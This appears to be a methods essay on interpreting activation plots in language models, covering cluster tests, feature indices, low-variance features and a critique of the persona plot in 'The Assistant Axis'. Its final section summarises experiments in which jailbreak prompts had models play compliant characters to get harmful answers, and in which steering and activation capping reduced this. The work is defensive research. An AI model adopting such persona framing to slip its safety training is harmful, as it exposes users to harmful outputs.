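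Holding out data does not necessarily prevent false positives. Gao, Bien and Witten clustered one half of a dataset, assigned each point in the other half to the nearest cluster, and compared the groups' averages in that second half. The false positives remained, because assigning points by position guarantees that the groups differ in position.

One test that works is to fix an axis using the first half of the inputs, then apply the dip test to the positions of all the held-out inputs along it, without assigning them to groups. If the activations come from one Gaussian, the distribution of held-out positions has a single peak on any axis. A ring seen edge-on has two peaks, however, so it can be mistaken for two clusters. Plotting the inputs that lie between the peaks on the other leading components can show whether they connect the peaks around an empty middle, as they would in a ring.

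Chakravarti and colleagues offer another held-out test. They fit one Gaussian and a mixture of two Gaussians to the first half, then calculate the logarithm of the ratio of the mixture's density to the single Gaussian's at each held-out input. If the average is more than 1.64 standard errors above zero, the mixture fits better at the 5% level. Neither model has to be correct. A covariance matrix for 1,000 coordinates has 500,500 distinct entries, so the data must first be reduced to a few components, using only the first half to choose them. A better fit also doesn't prove that there is a valley, because a mixture of two Gaussians with the same centre and different widths can describe long-tailed data better than a single Gaussian can.

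### Two indices for two-dimensional features

Interpretability researchers have also asked whether a pattern on a plane is one two-dimensional feature or two simpler features plotted together. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) proposed two indices for distinguishing these cases in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, while searching for circular representations of the days of the week and the months.

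The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations of the plane. If some rotation makes the coordinates independent, the index is zero and the pattern is just two separate features. The index is always zero for a Gaussian. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow strip around some line, with a half-width of 0.1 times the points' root-mean-square distance from that line. This index is high when the plane contains two features that are never active together. If half the points lie on one axis and half on the other, the index is at least 50%, compared with 8% for a Gaussian.

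A genuine two-dimensional feature should have a low mixture index and a high separability index, which, despite the name, means that the feature is hard to separate. Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features on both indices. The circles for weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, but the months fell to 105th when the two indices were combined differently. The indices were thus useful for drawing up a shortlist, and Engels and colleagues say that the resulting degree of reducibility may be subjective.

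Neither index tests for clusters. For example, a code that gives each dog breed its own direction is a mixture even though it has very clear clusters, and a smooth ring is a genuine two-dimensional feature with no clusters.

### What to report

- The number of inputs and coordinates, the layer and token, the treatment of outliers, and whether any inputs come from the same text.
- The PR, the effective rank and the variance share of each plotted component.
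- How many layers, panels and settings the researcher looked at.
- The score used to compare the plot with the null, the number of null datasets and the p-value.
- The held-out result on a fixed axis, including the distance between the peaks, the depth of the valley and the dip test.
- Any silhouette score, with its value on the null beside it.
- What the clusters correspond to, after checking length, wording and final token as well as the label of interest.

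### An invented case

Suppose a researcher runs 2,000 statements, half of them true, through a model and keeps the last token's activation at layer 14, a layer chosen in advance. Each activation has 4,096 coordinates. The researcher sets 1,000 statements aside and applies PCA to the other 1,000. The PR is 40, and the first two components account for 12% and 6% of the variance. A plot of these components shows two patches, one above the other, with about 60% and 40% of the statements. The draft caption reads "The model separates truth from falsehood."

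The two patches have a silhouette score of 0.05, and SigClust gives a p-value of 0.6, but both results are weak evidence against clusters here. The silhouette score is low because the separation between the patches accounts for only 5% of the total variance, even though they are about five standard deviations apart along the second component. Splitting the data in half along the first component would account for nearly 8%, so k-means splits it there, and SigClust tests that split instead of the one in the plot.

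The researcher next makes 199 matched-covariance nulls, all with a PR of exactly 40, and scores each plot by the larger of the dip statistics for its two axes. The real plot scores 0.05 and the highest null scores 0.015, so the p-value is 1/200, or 0.005. The activations are not a single Gaussian, but they could form a ring or a curve rather than clusters.

The two clusters are real. The 1,000 held-out statements form two peaks 4.8 standard deviations apart when projected onto the second component computed from the first half. The density in the valley is 14% of the height of the lower peak, and the dip test gives p < 0.001. Only 26 statements fall within half a standard deviation of the bottom of the valley, and they are scattered normally on the other leading components, so there is no sign of a ring.

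The last step is to compare the clusters with the labels. Half the statements in each cluster are true. Of the 403 statements in the smaller cluster, 391 contain a negation such as "not", compared with 9 of the 597 in the larger one. A probe trained on the first half of the statements predicts truth for 88% of the held-out statements, but the dip test finds no valley in the distribution of activations along the probe's direction. The corrected caption reads: "At layer 14, activations form two clusters, which match whether the statement contains a negation. Truth can be decoded, but true and false statements do not form separate clusters."

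## Whether visible structure matters to the model

The negation clusters in the invented case are real, but that analysis doesn't show that the model uses them. How much a direction affects the output depends on the later layers, which can amplify a small difference in the activations or be unaffected by a large one.

### An important feature with 5% of the variance

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small four-layer networks to answer two questions about 32 binary inputs. The easy question is what value one input has, and the hard one is whether the sum of four other inputs is odd. The answers are statistically independent, and the networks learned to give both perfectly, even on inputs held out from training. Both answers play the same role in the last layer before the output, because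 the network computes each from that layer with a single linear classifier.

Yet Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature accounts for over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one for only about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components shows two clean clusters that match the easy feature, and the hard feature isn't visible.

The participation ratio (PR) would not reveal the hard feature either. If the remaining 45% of the variance is spread thinly over many directions, the PR is 3.96, and it would rise only to 4.00 if the hard feature disappeared and its 5% were spread the same way.

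When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two components and ran the rest of the network, it still answered the easy question perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard question. t-SNE showed the hard feature somewhat better than PCA when there was only one easy feature. With enough easy features, the hard one was difficult to find in the t-SNE plots too, while the easy ones formed very clear clusters.

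They also checked that the network uses both directions. For each feature, they took the difference between the average activations with and without it, then added or subtracted multiples of this difference. This flipped the network's answer to the matching question on every test input without changing the other answer, except for extremely large shifts along the hard feature's direction. The hard answer flipped with a smaller shift, as expected, because the distance between two equal groups' averages is proportional to the square root of their variance share. At 5%, the groups are about a third as far apart as at 50%.

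Part of the bias comes from the order of learning. Networks usually learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A hard feature can also be computed in several ways that aren't linearly equivalent, which spreads its variance over more directions. Rare features had less variance than common ones, partly because variance depends on how often a feature occurs. If the distance between the average activations with and without the feature is the same, a feature present in 10% of inputs contributes 36% as much variance as one present in half of them.

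A reader can't correct for this by assuming that low-variance features are the complex ones. In one set of image experiments, shape accounted for more of the variance in residual networks' activations than colour did, although colour was easier to learn. Variance still has some use as a guide. Lampinen and colleagues cite work on a network trained on ordinary photographs, in which simpler features also tended to influence the network's decisions more.

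### Simplified models that fail on new data

A projection can preserve the information a model uses on familiar inputs but lose information it needs for new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. They tested the models on predicting the type of a closing bracket at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket.

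An attention head finds the partner by comparing a "query" vector for the current token with a "key" vector for each token so far. Friedman and colleagues used a method closely related to PCA to find the leading directions of the second layer's keys and queries on 1,000 training strings. They then projected the keys and queries onto a few of those directions and ran the rest of the model as usual.

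With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on nesting patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified version would underestimate how well the model generalises. The simplified vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions.

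When Friedman and colleagues replaced each key and query with the centre of its k-means cluster, the simplified model again matched the original well on familiar patterns and less well on new ones. So differences within a cluster, which look like noise in a plot, can carry information that the model uses.

They found a similar gap in larger models trained to complete Java code. In the most extreme case, they reduced one attention head's keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16. They then compared the simplified model with the original on characters that the original predicted correctly and that belonged to a name used earlier in the function. The two models agreed on 75% of these examples in Java, but on as few as 61% in programming languages the original had not been trained on. There was no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, so not every change of data produces one.

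The models were small, and the gap might shrink if the directions were fitted to a wider range of inputs. But the test is easy to repeat. A researcher can replace each activation with its projection onto the plotted components, run the remaining layers and compare the outputs, including on inputs unlike those used for the plot.

### Structure that belongs to the data

Activations can also have obvious structure that plays no part in the computation. Suppose a network receives pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but processes the two numbers separately, without using the relation between them. A plot of its activations could still show a curve, and a local estimate could correctly give a dimension of 1. Both would reflect the input data rather than what the network does with it.

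Some interpretability researchers argue from examples like this that studying one layer's activations in isolation tends to reveal features of the activations rather than of the model. In another of their examples, a network uses ten hidden units to approximate x². The next layer uses only one combination of the ten, which PCA won't necessarily isolate.

Others replied that a layer's activations contain everything the model needs for its prediction, so they are still a good place to start. They also pointed out that a researcher can change a candidate feature and see whether the output changes. The critics answered that this test gives some evidence but doesn't distinguish the model's own feature from a direction close to it.

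A more constructive reply was to use gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations. In the x² example, the gradient points exactly along the combination that the next layer uses. Comparing activations across layers is less reliable, because a layer that only rotates its input would preserve a curve even if the model never used it. The critics conceded that their argument doesn't rule out studying activations. The argument is much stronger against a plot alone than against a plot followed by an intervention.

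### The persona plot in "The Assistant Axis"

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) includes a plot and most of the evidence needed to judge it. Chat models normally answer as a helpful assistant, but they can play many other characters. The paper investigates where the default Assistant lies among them.

Lu and colleagues used a language model to help draw up 275 roles, such as "gamer" and "oracle". For each role, they combined five system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation) with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses from each of three models. Another language model judged whether each response played the role fully, played it partly while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the middle-layer activations over all response tokens, separately for full and partial role-play, and dropped averages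 based on fewer than ten responses. They then applied PCA to the remaining vectors, which numbered 377 to 463 for each model.

| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of variance | Share held by the first three | PR at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 53–70% | 8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 26–70% | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 11–70% | 39 |

The last two columns follow from the number of components needed to explain 70% of the variance. The main plot shows Llama, the model for which three components could leave out the most variance. Its caption would be more informative if it gave the exact share left out.

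The 70% figures support the claim that a modest number of directions separates the average roles. They don't show that individual responses are equally low-dimensional, because averaging removes most of the variation within a role. They also depend on the list of roles. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this list is probably incomplete and that their data may miss some dimensions of persona.

In 18,777 Assistant responses from a dataset of real chats, the persona components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance, depending on the model. A plot of those responses on the three persona axes would therefore leave out at least 66% of the variance. Lu and colleagues suggest that the remaining variance reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

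The 19.4% to 33.6% is a share of variance and doesn't measure how much of what the model does depends on persona. The hard feature in the binary task accounts for a small share of variance but is essential to the output. Some of the variance attributed to persona may also be unrelated to it, because topic and tone can vary along the same directions.

### An axis or separate clusters?

The first component runs from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator and consultant. Lu and colleagues fitted the PCA to the role vectors and then projected the default Assistant onto the components. The Assistant's projection was 3% of the range from one end of the first component, and at least 27% from either end of each of the next nine. This supports their reading of the first component as a scale of similarity to the Assistant.

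The study's design may have strengthened that component. There were only 275 roles, so at least 102 roles in Llama and 188 in Qwen must have two vectors, one for full and one for partial role-play. The partial vectors come from responses in which the model still identified as an AI, so they probably lie closer to the Assistant. Repeating the PCA with only the full role-play vectors would show how much the axis depends on the partial ones.

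The plot is weak evidence for or against clusters. Each point is the average for one role, so the density of points depends on which roles are on the list. A gap between "consultant" and "ghost" might exist only because the list omits the characters in between. A claim about clusters would require activations from individual responses and a test in the full space. Lu and colleagues describe an axis and make no claim about clusters. They say that post-training places the model in a region of persona space but ties it there only loosely.

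In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask whether personas are distinct enough to count as separate minds. They conclude that low dimensionality alone doesn't make personas discrete, since roles could shade gradually into one another. They suggest that there may be stable regions that the model tends to enter and stay in, and they see partial evidence for at least three, with the Assistant as the strongest candidate.

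A static plot can't show whether a model tends to stay in one region, because that depends on how the model moves during a conversation. The conversation data in *The Assistant Axis* give mixed support for such a tendency. Models stayed near the Assistant end during coding help, but drifted away when users discussed the model's own nature or, in most cases, confided emotional problems. The latest user message predicted the next response's position well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), and Lu and colleagues found that it mattered more than the previous position. If models tended strongly to stay in a region, the previous position should matter a lot. But each user message also depends on the conversation so far, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two influences.

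In *PersonaManifold*, a later study with many more characters, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) collected average activations for about 2,000 personas in three smaller models and estimated an intrinsic dimension of 15 to 23. They report that professional roles form dense groups while fictional characters are more isolated. They base this on a measure of curvature on a nearest-neighbour graph, and the difference remained when they compared personas in equally dense regions. This suggests that the space isn't uniform, but curvature doesn't establish that sparse gaps separate the groups.

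### Agreement between models and methods

Lu and colleagues measured how similarly the models arrange the roles along each component. For the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. For the second, it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between either model and Gemma. For the third, it was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama and close to zero between either model and Gemma. The first axis of the plot therefore shows structure that all three models share, while the third may be particular to one.

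Gemma's base version, which had no training as an assistant, gave similar components. Its first component had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the chat model's (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). But Lu and colleagues fed the base model the responses that the chat model had written. Because both versions processed the same text, some of the agreement may reflect differences among the responses, such as whether the prose was theatrical or analytical.

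They also computed a difference-of-means axis, running from the full role-play vectors to the default activation. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in the middle layer of all three models. Zero, the approximate similarity of two random directions in thousands of dimensions, is too low a baseline because differences between averages tend to point along high-variance directions. In Gemma, the first component holds at least 17.5% of the variance among the role vectors, so even an arbitrary difference with the same covariance would typically have a similarity of about 0.4. The match is still good, but less remarkable than a comparison with zero would suggest.

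In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier version of the plotted model, the first component did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles, and the default activation wasn't at one end. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the second method, the difference of averages, for other models. The property with the most variance can evidently change from one version of a model to the next.

### What steering adds

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to a model's activations while it generates text. Lu and colleagues gave three models 50 Assistant-like roles, such as lawyer or debugger, and asked them questions like "Who are you?" Without steering, the models usually still identified as an AI. Steering away from the Assistant made all three more likely to claim another identity, and Qwen often invented a human life story. Stronger steering tended to produce mystical, theatrical prose.

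They also used 1,100 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. These jailbreaks told the model to play a character likely to comply. Without steering, 65.3% to 88.5% of them produced harmful responses. Steering towards the Assistant lowered the rate significantly. Steering along the first principal component had similar effects to steering along the difference of averages, so the results also apply to the plotted axis.

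These experiments show that later layers respond to the axis in roughly the way you would expect from its name, which resolves much of the concern that the axis might describe only the data. They don't show that the model normally relies on the axis to the same degree, because a large shift along it can produce activations that never occur naturally.

A gentler intervention, activation capping, helps with this. It changes an activation only if its position on the axis is below a threshold, and then raises the position to that threshold. Lu and colleagues set the threshold near the average for default responses, so the corrected positions are within the ordinary range. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four capability tests. This is better evidence that low positions on the axis contribute to the harmful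 behaviour. The exact figure may be slightly too high, because Lu and colleagues used the same tests to choose the layers and threshold from many combinations.

Successful steering also doesn't identify a unique direction. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) point out that adding any component that has no effect on later layers gives a different vector with the same effect. Across two small models and five traits, adding a random perpendicular direction to a steering vector changed the measured trait by only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average.

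They also compared vectors from two extraction methods. The effects differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations, even for a pair that pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54). The effects could be similar because neither vector does much, so this result is convincing only if both clearly change the output compared with no steering. *The Assistant Axis* contains a milder example, in which two versions of the axis can be up to 45 degrees apart and still steer the models similarly.

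The choice of outcome measure also matters. *Many Are My Names* (2026) steers individual sparse-autoencoder features and measures how far the activations move along an Assistant–persona axis. A feature can score well on this measure because its direction is close to the axis, so the study adds a control matched for geometry. Lu and colleagues avoid this problem by judging the text the models produce.

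Their steering results concern only the first axis of the plot. They interpreted the second and third by looking at which roles lie at each end, and they say a firmer interpretation would need steering experiments. Even the first axis leaves out differences that matter. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant along it, but Qwen gave more harmful responses after playing a demon.

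Steering also does not settle whether personas form a continuum or separate groups. The share of responses with a new identity could rise gradually because each response changes gradually, or because each prompt has its own threshold at which the model switches abruptly. Steering a single prompt in small steps, with many responses at each step, would help distinguish these two explanations.
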